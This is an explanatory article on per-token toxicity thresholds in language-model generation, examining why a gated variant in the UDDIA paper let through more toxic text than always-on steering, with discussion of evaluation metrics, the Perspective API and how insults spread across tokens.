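# Per-token toxicity thresholds in language-model generation, and why they can do worse than correcting the whole sequence

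## What is a per-token toxicity threshold?

Language models sometimes produce insults, slurs and threats, even after a harmless opening, because the web text they learned from contains them. Developers can retrain a model to make such output rarer, or they can *steer* it, which means changing its output during generation without retraining. A per-token toxicity threshold limits how often the system steers. At every small step of generation, a classifier scores the text for toxicity, and the system steers only if the score passes a fixed value. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) tested such a threshold on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The threshold led to more toxic text than steering at every step, whether or not the system also replayed whole sequences. Several later studies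 report good results with rules of this kind.

### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units, using a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. For example, a tokenizer might split "grumpiness" into "gr", "ump" and "iness". A phrase nearly always takes several tokens.

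From the tokens it has so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and starts again. Each such round is a *decoding step*, and it adds one token. The *prefix* is the prompt plus everything generated so far, in other words the unfinished text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, write the probability of a whole sequence of T tokens as a product of these steps:

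p(s₁, …, s_T) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_T | s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

The software draws one token at a time, so a classifier that runs at every step has only part of a sentence to work with, and sometimes only part of a word. An unfinished phrase can look innocent. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the prompts that drew toxic text from every model they tried. Some of the harmless-looking ones broke off inside a stock expression, such as "full of-".

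### The gate as a rule

A *per-token gate* has three parts. The classifier turns the text into a score, s. The *gate threshold*, τ, is the score above which the gate intervenes. The correction is whatever then changes the next token. Together they make a rule:

> If s(prefix) > τ, steer; otherwise, sample as usual.

"As usual" means drawing from the model's own probabilities, untouched. The parts are separable, and it helps to keep them apart, since a gate can fail through a poor classifier, a badly placed threshold or a weak correction. Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA* (short for "gated toxicity avoidance"), put the same gate in front of four different steering methods. For those that reweight the model's probabilities, their rule amounts to

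p_gated(token) ∝ p(token | prefix) × d^g

where d is a second model's estimate that the text, with this token added, is non-toxic, and g is the gate. If the score passes the threshold, g is 1 and the estimate counts. If not, g is 0, d^g equals 1, and the model's own probability stands.

Their gate scores the prefix *with the candidate token already attached*. Other gates compute their score before the next token is chosen. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) read the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers it computes internally at each step, and replace it with h + m·α·v. The vector v is a fixed direction that tracks the unwanted behaviour, α sets how far and which way to push, and m is the gate, which is 1 to apply the push and 0 to leave the state unchanged. (In the simpler of their two gates, the score measures closeness to the *wanted* behaviour,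 so a low score triggers the push.) A gate that includes the candidate can reject an offensive word before it enters the text, while one that runs on the prefix alone has to detect signs that the word is coming or it reacts one step late.

Some gates have no hard cut-off. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares CAST, which switches steering on or off at a threshold, with DSAS, which scales steering according to how strongly a probe detects the unwanted behaviour. If the gate stays at 1, either method steers at every decoding step, whatever the toxicity score. This is called *always-on steering*.

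### One sentence, three treatments

Suppose the prompt is "The soup at" and the model, without intervention, would continue "the new café was a complete disaster". In this example, "disaster" stands in for an offensive word, and each word is one token.

With a per-token gate at τ = 0.5, the first six words score close to zero and the model samples them without correction. At the seventh step it proposes "disaster", the score jumps to, say, 0.8, and the correction lowers that word's probability. The model draws "surprise" instead, so one step out of seven has changed.

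Always-on steering applies the correction at all seven steps. It may well remove "disaster", but it also affects the choice of "new" and "complete", so the result could be "The soup at the lovely café was a real treat", which is polite but has a different meaning. Kim and Cho illustrate this side effect with a steering method that lowers the probability of "stupid" as intended, but also lowers that of "bad" and raises that of "good".

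*Sequence-level correction* lets the model finish the sentence before a judge scores it. If the sentence fails, the system replays, rewrites or replaces it, perhaps with "The soup at the new café was not to everyone's taste". The system can also generate several drafts and keep the least toxic, or pass a toxic draft to a second model for rewriting. Saglam and Kalogerias score the finished continuation, slightly adjust the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and generate again until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. The replay procedure that Yang and colleagues call "redo" is also a sequence-level correction, although poor fluency triggers it rather than toxicity.

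### Why steer only sometimes

Steering can damage text even when the prompts are harmless. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is to a language model, from 23.0 to 41.2 and made the answers more repetitive. They attribute this to the many tokens that already agree with the target behaviour. Steering those tokens gains almost nothing, but it still moves the model's internal state away from the states that occurred in training, and the displacement builds up over the sequence. Kim and Cho add another cause, the data used to train steering methods. The labels apply to whole texts, so the methods treat every token in a toxic text as toxic and also learn to avoid topics and tones that often accompany toxicity.

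Steering also slows generation, by an average factor of 6.75 across the three methods that Kim and Cho timed. Gehman and colleagues found that PPLM, an older method that adjusts hidden states with gradients from a toxicity classifier, took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

Most of this effort goes to steps that did not need it. Unsteered GPT-2 wrote toxic text in only 1.85% of Kim and Cho's samples, averaged over topics from restaurant reviews to news, but in 13.1% when the topic was anger. A gate is meant to apply the correction only at the steps that need it. Saving time this way depends on the classifier being much faster than the correction, because the classifier still has to run at every step.

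### How researchers measure the result

The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic, and the rest test whether a model produces toxic text from a non-toxic prompt. In the original set-up, the model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and a classifier scores every continuation.

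That classifier is the Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, insulting or unreasonable one that is likely to drive others out of a conversation. Gehman and colleagues count a continuation as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, and they read the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real stream of text, so a score of 0.5 is weak evidence of how often such comments do harm in practice. They also note that the training data's labellers could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, although the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on readers. The service also scores each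 snippet in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom.

The 0.5 in this test sorts finished continuations for the statistics. It is separate from the gate's threshold, τ, which triggers steering during generation and can be much lower. Kim and Cho set theirs at 0.005, though they used a different classifier.

Researchers usually report three figures from the test. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one sampled continuation is toxic. *Average maximum toxicity* is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over the prompts. For GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones, and an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and 0.75. *Perplexity* is used to measure fluency. A second, usually larger, model computes the probability of each token in the continuation, and the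 perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A value of 20 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a choice among twenty equally likely tokens at every step. Researchers treat lower values as more fluent, but this is only roughly right. When Yang and colleagues compared perplexity with human ratings sentence by sentence, the correlation was a moderate 0.41.

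### Why figures do not travel between studies

Toxicity probability, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation, depends on how many continuations one samples. If each of a model's continuations has a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among k is 1 − 0.95^k. Another model could have the same overall rate by being toxic 10% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half.

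| Continuations per prompt | 5% on every prompt | 10% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |

Each model's toxicity stays the same from one row to the next. The second column also shows that a figure for 5 samples can't be converted into a figure for 25 without knowing how toxicity is distributed over the prompts. Maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2's expected maximum with no prompt was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

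The effect is large in published work. Yang and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 18.9% for one configuration of their method with 25 samples on each of 10,000 prompts, and 4.3% for the same configuration with 5 samples on each of a subset of 1,000. Papers also use the same name for different measures. Saglam and Kalogerias define the toxicity rate as the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three. Fereidouni and colleagues define it as the share of all continuations that are toxic, with ten per prompt, and use a different classifier to score them. The first imaginary model would score 14% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

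Perplexity is no more consistent across tests. GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25.45 in Yang and colleagues' main comparison but 4.13 in Saglam and Kalogerias' test, which used more provocative prompts and a sampling setting that makes the model nearly always pick its most likely token.

Jigsaw also retrained the scorer from time to time without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Mixing old and new scores can produce misleading comparisons. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a toxicity probability of 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, about half the 52.0% in Yang and colleagues' table. Its figures for four older detoxification methods match that table to the last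 digit. By these figures, PPLM, at 0.518, would make the model twice as toxic as leaving it alone. The most likely explanation is that the baseline was rescored while the other scores were copied from earlier work.

Saglam and Kalogerias avoided the problem by rerunning and rescoring every baseline, which will soon be impossible. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

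## What did the experiment that compared them find?

The comparison comes from a small table in an appendix to a paper by Yang and colleagues, presented as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They designed their system, UDDIA (unified detoxifying and debiasing with inference-time adaptive optimization), to reduce toxicity and social bias together, because a model steered away from toxicity can start treating demographic groups less equally. A per-token toxicity gate was one of the designs they tried and left out. In their toxicity experiments, they generated 20-token continuations with GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and about 0.7 billion parameters.

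### The classifier and where it came from

UDDIA's toxicity classifier comes from PPLM, the slow gradient-based method mentioned earlier. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) proposed steering a large language model with a classifier thousands of times smaller. Their classifier has a single layer and averages the language model's hidden states over all the tokens so far, then turns the average into a probability. For toxicity, they trained it on online comments from a public Jigsaw competition.

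The averaging matters for any threshold placed on the score, because each token's direct share of the average shrinks as the text grows. After a prompt of twelve tokens, the first generated token contributes one thirteenth of the average and the twentieth contributes one thirty-second. An offensive word can still move the score a good deal, because later hidden states also carry information about earlier words.

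PPLM uses this classifier to work out a direction in which to push. At every decoding step it computes how the model's stored record of the prefix, H, would have to change for the classifier to give the wanted attribute a higher probability. It then moves H a little that way:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here a is the desired attribute (non-toxicity), ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH, α sets the step size, and γ sets how much the method evens out strong and weak gradients. After three to ten of these updates, the model recomputes the next token's probabilities and samples from them. To keep the text fluent, the method penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities and blends the altered probabilities with the original ones.

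Dathathri and colleagues call the procedure greedy. Toxicity is a property of the whole sequence, but each update considers only the next token. In their tests, the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts that an optimiser had built to provoke racist output. But on three one-word prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, it fell for two (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) and rose for the third (from 8% to 10%).

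### The update in UDDIA

Yang and colleagues kept the classifier and PPLM's toxicity loss, and changed what the gradient acts on. They leave the record of the prefix alone and adjust the model's *bias terms*, which are constants that a layer adds to its results (the name has nothing to do with social bias). They adjust them only in the upper layers, so the gradient calculation doesn't have to run back through the whole network. They also make one update per decoding step and drop the penalty for departing from the original model. A single step goes like this:

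1. The model draws a provisional token.
2. The classifier scores the prefix with that token attached.
3. The gradient adjusts the bias terms in the upper layers.
4. The adjusted model draws the token again, and this draw stays in the text.

The bias terms then return to their original values before the next step. Any lasting effect passes through the tokens already chosen.

The outline of UDDIA's algorithm places the condition "if needs to intervene" between the first two operations. For toxicity, the standard version always intervenes, while the gated variant intervenes only if the classifier's toxicity probability exceeds a threshold. The model has already drawn a provisional token before this check, so the score appears to cover that token as well as the prefix.

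In the main test, which used only non-toxic prompts, UDDIA's toxicity probability was 18.9%, compared with 51.8% for PPLM, and it took half as long per token (0.70 seconds against 1.40). The two methods share a classifier, so how they apply the gradient appears to make a large difference. But part of the gap may come from mixing old and new scores, because the PPLM figure came from an earlier publication. *Goodtriever* (2023), which included UDDIA among its baselines, rescored the results to avoid this. Human ratings are some evidence that the steering worked. Three raters scored 200 continuations from each system for toxicity, from 1 (least toxic) to 5, and the average was 1.66 for GPT-2 and 1.20 for UDDIA.

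### Redo

Adjusting many layers at every step reduces toxicity but garbles the text, while adjusting few keeps the text fluent but reduces toxicity less. Redo sets the number of layers separately for each continuation.

The system starts by tuning the upper 18 layers and generates all 20 tokens. If the perplexity of the result exceeds a limit, it discards the continuation and generates again from the prompt with 15 layers tuned, then 12, and so on. It keeps the first continuation that meets the limit, or the most fluent one if none does. Read literally, this description implies that the final attempt tunes no layers, which makes it ordinary GPT-2.

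Redo doesn't use toxicity to decide whether to replay or what to keep, and each replay steers more weakly than the one before, so one would expect it to let slightly more toxic text through. In the main test, when Yang and colleagues tightened the perplexity limit from 40 to 30, average perplexity fell from 26.92 to 22.64 and, as expected, toxicity probability rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

Part of the gain in perplexity comes from redo selecting text by the same kind of measure that the evaluation reports. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used perplexity for the limit because it was already their measure of fluency, and that another measure would also work. Their human raters gave UDDIA a lower fluency score than unsteered GPT-2 (3.77 against 3.86 out of 5), although UDDIA had the lower perplexity.

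Perplexity also rises for reasons unrelated to steering. Unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 60.22 on 2,019 prompts in African American English, compared with 26.63 on matching prompts in standard American English. UDDIA took 1.12 seconds per token on the African American English prompts and 0.74 on the standard ones, which suggests more replays and therefore weaker steering. Its toxicity probability was also higher on the African American English prompts, at 33.1% against 21.1%. Redo is probably not the main cause of this difference, since DExperts, a steering method without replay, had a gap of about the same size.

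### The three-way comparison

Yang and colleagues ran the ablation, a test that removes or swaps one component at a time, on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled five continuations for each. All three configurations tune the upper 18 layers when they steer. Redo had a perplexity limit of 30, and the gate had a threshold of 0.005, which Yang and colleagues describe as tuned.

| Configuration | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
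|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering with redo | 20.1% | 4.3% | 22.40 |
| Always-on steering without redo | 20.5% | 4.0% | 47.08 |
| Per-token gate, without redo | 29.8% | 14.3% | 37.57 |

The gate did worse than always-on steering with redo on all three measures. Yang and colleagues conclude that redo detoxifies better than the token-level strategy. That is correct as a comparison of the top and bottom rows, but those configurations differ both in whether they steer at every step and in whether they replay. The middle row lets us separate the two differences.

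Neither the gate nor always-on steering without redo replays anything, and they differ mainly in whether the system steers at every step. With the gate, 143 prompts in 1,000 led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 40 under always-on steering. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, but if each prompt counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.3 percentage points. The difference is 10.3 points, far too large to be explained by sampling chance.

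Adding redo to always-on steering changed toxicity probability from 4.0% to 4.3%, a difference of three prompts in 1,000, which is well within the noise. Redo did repair fluency, cutting perplexity by more than half. The low toxicity in this experiment came from steering at every step, which involved no check of the finished sequence.

The table is not evidence for checking whole sequences for toxicity rather than individual tokens, because none of the three configurations checks a finished sequence for toxicity. Methods that do so exist, but evidence for them has to come from other experiments.

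The gate lowered perplexity by a fifth compared with always-on steering, from 47.08 to 37.57, which is the kind of benefit a gate is meant to provide. However, more than three times as many prompts drew toxic text. Redo lowered perplexity much more, with almost no increase in toxicity.

The threshold was 0.005, so the gate left a step alone only when the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity was half a percent or less. Always-on steering also intervened at those steps, and its output was far less toxic. So a good part of its effect seems to have come from steering at steps that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless.

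One published sample illustrates how that could happen. Given a prompt about a Labrador who "took matters into her own paws and", GPT-2 wrote that the dog killed her owner's cat. In UDDIA's version, she helped save a little girl's life. The continuations differ from the first word, before any offensive phrase has begun. This shows why intervening at a harmless-looking step might matter later, but a single sample proves little, since two runs of the same unsteered model can diverge just as early.

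### How far the result reaches

The table lacks two useful rows. One is unsteered GPT-2 on the same prompts with five continuations each. Without it, readers can tell that the gate removed less toxicity than always-on steering, but not how much it removed. The 52.0% from the main test can't be used instead, because it is based on 25 continuations per prompt. The other missing row is the gate combined with redo. Redo improved fluency for always-on steering with so little downside that it might have helped the gate in a similar way.

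The gated variant also differs from always-on steering in that, when it intervenes, it can repeat the update within the same decoding step, whereas always-on steering updates once. This is unlikely to explain the rise in toxicity, because extra updates should make the text less toxic. But repeated updates can damage fluency, so a gate that updated only once might have had a perplexity below 37.57.

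A bigger gap is that the table has only one threshold. At a threshold of 0 the gate would steer at practically every step, and at 1 it would never steer, so each value in between gives a different compromise between toxicity and fluency. Testing a single setting can mislead. Saglam and Kalogerias ran another steering method, RAD, at several strengths. Raising the strength from 10 to 100 lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.037 to 0.027, while perplexity rose modestly from 3.78 to 4.44. Raising it from 300 to 500 lowered toxicity by only 0.001 and increased perplexity from 7.91 to 11.93, so a test at 500 alone would have made RAD look worse than it does at lower strengths.

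The word "tuned" suggests that Yang and colleagues tried other toxicity thresholds, but they report no range or results for them. For their social-bias gate, they searched between 0.005 and 0.25. If they used the same range here, the value they chose was at its lower end, so an even lower threshold might have done better. They also tuned UDDIA's settings on the same 1,000 prompts, with five continuations each, that they used for the ablation, so the comparison may favour the version they worked on most.

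The merits of steering less often may also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues found that UDDIA's effect on social bias weakened as GPT-2 got larger, and they left open whether the method would work on a model the size of GPT-3. Steering settings also don't carry over reliably between models. In *UniDetox* (2025), one setting of DExperts produced a perplexity of 69.27 on GPT-2 XL and 25.92 on OPT-6.7B. With another method, task arithmetic, perplexity at a single setting varied more than tenfold, from 25.81 on OPT-6.7B to 275.51 on Falcon-7B.

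The ablation also leaves out ordinary text that needs no correction, where a gate would help most. Yang and colleagues did measure the effect of always-on steering on such text, using perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the upper 18 layers tuned throughout. Redo could not help, because the test scores existing text. Perplexity rose from 22.79 for GPT-2 Large to 1,580 with steering, compared with 45,707 for DExperts. They attributed most of the increase to the classifiers and steering models, which were trained on data from a narrow domain such as online comments. A gate that left steering off for encyclopedia articles would avoid nearly all of the increase, but they report no such test of the gated variant.

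### A gate that worked in the same paper

For social bias, Yang and colleagues chose a per-token gate as their standard method. Its signal is quite different from a toxicity score. They start with words associated with each group, such as female and male words, and use the model's numerical representations of those words to estimate which next tokens are typical of text about each group. At every decoding step they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with each group's typical distribution. The measure is the Hellinger distance,

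H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) · q(x)))

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the model's probabilities lie much closer to one group's distribution than to the other's, by more than a threshold, the system adjusts the bias terms and repeats until the imbalance drops below the threshold. The thresholds were 0.12 for gender and 0.015 for race.

On the smallest GPT-2, human raters scored gender bias at 3.60 out of 5 without steering and 2.88 with gated steering. Fluency fell from 4.03 to 3.82, and generation took about 16% longer. These figures don't show that gated steering beat always-on steering, because the comparison was with no steering. Yang and colleagues also varied the gate's threshold and found that it gave them flexible control over the balance between bias and fluency, but they published no such curve for toxicity.

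The imbalance signal is unusually well suited to a decision at each step. It is a property of the model's probabilities at that step, so the gate can detect a problem before the token is final or the phrase is complete. The update acts on those same probabilities.

Later work on social bias supports acting selectively. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAO*, reused UDDIA's losses and bias-term updates but argued that constraining every word is excessive. They proved that a text's sentiment, for example, is independent of the group mentioned if no new token, given the words before it, carries information about both. A system can then leave one of the two unconstrained at each step. Liu and colleagues tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters and reported a better balance of fairness and fluency than earlier methods. Their condition on individual steps guarantees a property of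 the whole text, whereas Yang and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee for a toxicity threshold.

Combining the two parts of UDDIA lowered toxicity probability in the main test to 6.5%, from 18.9% for the detoxifier alone, with perplexity almost unchanged at 22.76. It is unclear whether the gate contributed, because the paper describes the combined system inconsistently. According to the main text, the system uses both redo and token-level intervention, but according to the appendix, it follows the detoxifier's rule and steers at every step.

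### Two explanations, neither tested

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the toxicity gate's poor result, but test neither. Toxic content "might span many tokens", so detoxification needs more attention to context than a token-level rule provides. The classifier is also "not a perfect indicator", so a threshold on its score can be inaccurate.

The appeal to context needs some care. In their paper, "context-aware" refers to a term in the loss,

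L_c = Σ p(x | prefix) × KL[ p(a | x, prefix) ‖ p(a | x) ]

where the sum runs over possible next tokens x, a is the attribute (toxic or not), and KL measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The term compares the toxicity of a token together with its prefix to the toxicity of the token alone. But the gate already takes the prefix into account, because its classifier averages over every token so far, and all three configurations use that classifier. Reviewing the finished text can't be the missing ingredient either, since always-on steering without redo does no reviewing. A narrower version of the explanation survives. The score may stay low until a toxic phrase is nearly complete, and by then the gate has let the opening words through. Always-on steering would have been pushing against the phrase from its first token.

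Always-on steering does well with the same imperfect classifier that the threshold method uses, but the two methods use it differently. A threshold needs the classifier's score to be at the right level at each step, whereas gradient steering needs only a useful direction for the update. In PPLM's formula, with γ set to 1, the update has the same length whether the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity is 0.1% or 50%. If UDDIA's update behaves similarly, always-on steering can use weak signals that the threshold discards.

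Some fairly simple measurements would have helped to decide between these accounts, such as recording the classifier's scores in the steps before each toxic phrase, or keeping the gate and replacing the classifier with a better one. The answer also depends on what the score is meant to measure. A low score halfway through an insult is an error only if the classifier is meant to predict how the text will end, rather than to judge the words so far.

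## How can toxicity spread over several tokens escape a check at each one?

A gate that uses the whole prefix, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, can in principle catch an insult of any length. Whether it does depends on when the classifier scores the text, what it can recognise, and how strongly the system reacts.

### Insults larger than a token

A tokenizer might split "blockhead" into "block" and "head". Neither piece is rude by itself, and the insult exists only once the second is added. The same is true of fixed phrases such as "waste of space", which consists of three ordinary words. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, list such phrases among the main difficulties in locating the toxic part of a text.

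Other insults depend on an earlier clause. In "We wanted someone who would never ask a difficult question, so we hired you", the last four words are friendly on their own, and a classifier has to connect them with the opening to recognise the insult. Some hostility involves no offensive word at all, as in the condescending "Don't worry, the grown-ups will do the sums".

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, argue that toxic meaning is often "contextual and compositional" and emerges only in the full continuation. Mistral-7B, an open model, continued one of their prompts, "So, I'm starting to think she's full", with "of" and a swear word. The text is harmless until the last word of the idiom, as in the "full of-" prompts that Gehman and colleagues noticed.

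### Firing late, or never

Suppose the prompt is "Your speech was" and the model continues "a great help to everyone who needed a nap". Each word is one token, and the gate threshold is 0.5. The scores below are invented, and each covers the text up to and including its word.

| Word | a | great | help | to | everyone | who | needed | a | nap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

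For the first eight words, the text reads as a compliment and the gate does nothing. If the gate scores only the prefix, its score before the ninth word is still 0.04, so "nap" is added without correction. The gate fires one step later, when it can affect only the words after the insult.

A gate that also scores the candidate word fires at "nap", before the word is added. But the eight words before it are already fixed, and they make an insulting ending likely. Suppose the model assigns a combined probability of 80% to insulting endings such as "nap", "rest" and "lie-down", and 20% to harmless ones such as "reminder". A correction that cuts the probability of every insulting ending to a quarter of its original value leaves 20% for insulting endings and 20% for harmless ones. After rescaling, half of all continuations still end in an insult.

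The gate may also never trigger a correction. "Nap" is a harmless word, and a classifier that relies mainly on offensive vocabulary might score even the finished sentence at 0.10, so the insult would pass every check.

### What a perfect gate would do

These failures come from particular weaknesses in the gate. A gate without them would score each candidate token together with the whole prefix, always classify the text so far correctly as toxic or non-toxic, and be able to reject any candidate.

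If the prompt is harmless, the text stays harmless after every step, including the last, because the gate blocks any token that would make it toxic. However many tokens an insult takes, one of them completes it, and the gate blocks that one. In the example, it would reject "nap", "rest" and "lie-down", and the sentence would end with "reminder" instead.

The argument assumes that a harmless continuation exists at every step. With about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, one nearly always exists, though it may be awkward. When Singh and colleagues steered Mistral-7B, it continued "she's full" with "of it" and moved on to experts who say the economy is recovering. After a prompt that called someone ignorant, it drifted into remarks about curse words. The argument also assumes that the prompt is harmless. If the prompt is already toxic, there may be no next token that makes the whole text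 harmless, so the gate has to judge what the continuation adds.

A perfect gate of this kind would also block some harmless text. "I hate you being away so often" is affectionate, but the model could not write it because the gate would veto "I hate you", which is hostile on its own. The gate guarantees only that no toxic text comes out, and it can do so without predicting how the text will end. A rule that did predict the ending could be more permissive.

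So spreading an insult over several tokens can make the output more toxic only if the classifier scores the text before the token that completes the insult is added, the correction is too weak to keep that token out, or the classifier misses the finished insult.

### Which weaknesses could the 2022 gate have had?

Timing is probably not the main problem, since the gate's score appears to cover the provisional token. But the model might replace that token after the check. In the short outline of UDDIA's algorithm, a token that passes the check stays in the text, while in the detailed pseudocode the model draws the token again at the end of every step. If the gated variant also redrew tokens, the model could draw "reminder", pass the check, and then draw "nap" without a second check. With the probabilities above, this would happen in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8). Yang and colleagues don't specify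 which procedure they used for the gate.

The correction was weaker than a veto because adjusting bias terms doesn't forbid any particular token. The gated variant could repeat the adjustment, but the description doesn't show that it continued until a safe token came up.

Always-on steering used the same kind of correction and let through much less toxic text, so the correction's weakness alone can't explain the difference, but weakness combined with late firing could. Suppose, for illustration, that toxicity is spread over three successive steps, all of which the model must take to reach a toxic ending, and that each correction halves the chance of the next step. Always-on steering reduces the chance of the ending to one eighth of what it was, while a gate that fires only at the last step reduces it to one half. If this is what happened, a stronger correction at the last step might have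 closed much of the gap between the two methods, without any review of the finished sequence.

However, the gate's threshold was 0.005, so in the example above it would have fired at the first word, which scored 0.01. The gate could have fired late only if the classifier gave the opening of a toxic phrase a score of 0.005 or less, which is possible because the opening may be harmless.

The gate's small classifier may also miss the finished insult, but the way toxicity was measured limits how much such misses can explain. The gate's 14.3% counts only continuations that reached 0.5 on Perspective, so it excludes subtler hostility. A recognisable insult that the small classifier underrated seems more likely to pass the gate and still reach 0.5 than an insinuation with no offensive words.

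### How much text an insult takes up

The best evidence on spread comes from people who marked the toxic parts of online comments. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 91 teams tried to locate such passages automatically. The organisers took 10,629 posts that earlier raters had judged toxic from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Up to seven new raters per post highlighted the word sequences responsible, and a character counted as toxic if a majority had highlighted it. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.61 on an initial sample, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

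Most of the highlighted passages, or spans, in the training data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives an average span length of 2.29 words, in posts that average 35 words. The longest span has 176 words, so a few long passages probably pull the average up. A two-word insult may take three or four tokens, but this is still a small part of a post.

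A simple word list did surprisingly well in the competition. One team collected words that often appeared inside the highlighted spans and rarely outside them, then marked those words wherever they occurred. The list scored 65.0% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly marked text. The winning system, which combined several neural networks, scored 70.8%, and random marking scored 12.2%. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs's system, designed to handle whole expressions as well as single words, scored 68.5%. Context therefore helped, but vocabulary alone was enough to reach most of the winning score. For toxicity of this sort, the text scored by a gate that includes the candidate token would usually contain the decisive word.

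The span lengths understate how far toxicity spreads through a comment. The organisers told raters to highlight nothing if the whole comment was toxic, so the most diffuse cases have no span and aren't counted in the average. Majority voting also shortens spans, because it keeps only the words that most raters highlighted. If their highlights don't overlap, it keeps nothing.

*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) found no marked span in 6.1% of the toxic samples in the SemEval data and 1.8% of those in a second data set. Such posts may be more common in the competition's test set, where posts had 0.92 spans on average, so at least 8% had none. In an example from *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a post calls a family "silver spoon parasites", but no part of the phrase is marked. The percentages above don't show how often toxicity is diffuse, because a missing span can also mean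 that the raters disagreed or didn't find the comment toxic. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, many teams did extremely poorly on posts without spans because their systems marked something anyway.

All of this concerns comments people wrote on sites where they expected moderation. GPT-2's 20-token continuations may have a different mix of swearing, insult and insinuation.

### Hostility that stays implicit

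Hostile text can receive a low toxicity score when it contains no offensive words. *XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for rewriting toxic text and scored the original texts with Perspective. Comments from a Jigsaw competition on toxic language averaged 0.738, but test-set posts from a blog about microaggressions, everyday remarks that carry social bias, averaged only 0.258. A gate that used Perspective with a threshold of 0.5 would probably miss most of these posts, however often it checked them. A much lower threshold might catch more of them, along with more harmless text.

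There is less evidence for implicit toxicity in the output of language models. Singh and colleagues print four unsteered completions to illustrate their argument about context, and all four contain swearing. The "she's full" example shows how a harmless opening can lead to an offensive word, and so how a gate can fire late, but it doesn't show hostility that a classifier would miss. Their classifier-gated variant also worked well on the same model, so toxicity that depends on context doesn't always escape a gate.

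### Deleting one token at a time

Removal tests offer a more direct way to measure how concentrated toxicity is. They delete a token, score the text again, and attribute the fall in the score to that token:

Δᵢ = score(text) − score(text without token i)

In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such a test to repair a model by editing its weights. Their software scores a continuation after every token and stops at the first point where toxicity passes 0.1. It then deletes each of the last five tokens in turn and selects the one whose removal lowers the score most. They look back because toxicity often depends on context, so the token at which the score rises may not be the one most responsible. They don't report how often these two tokens differ, which would be a good measure of how toxicity spreads across tokens.

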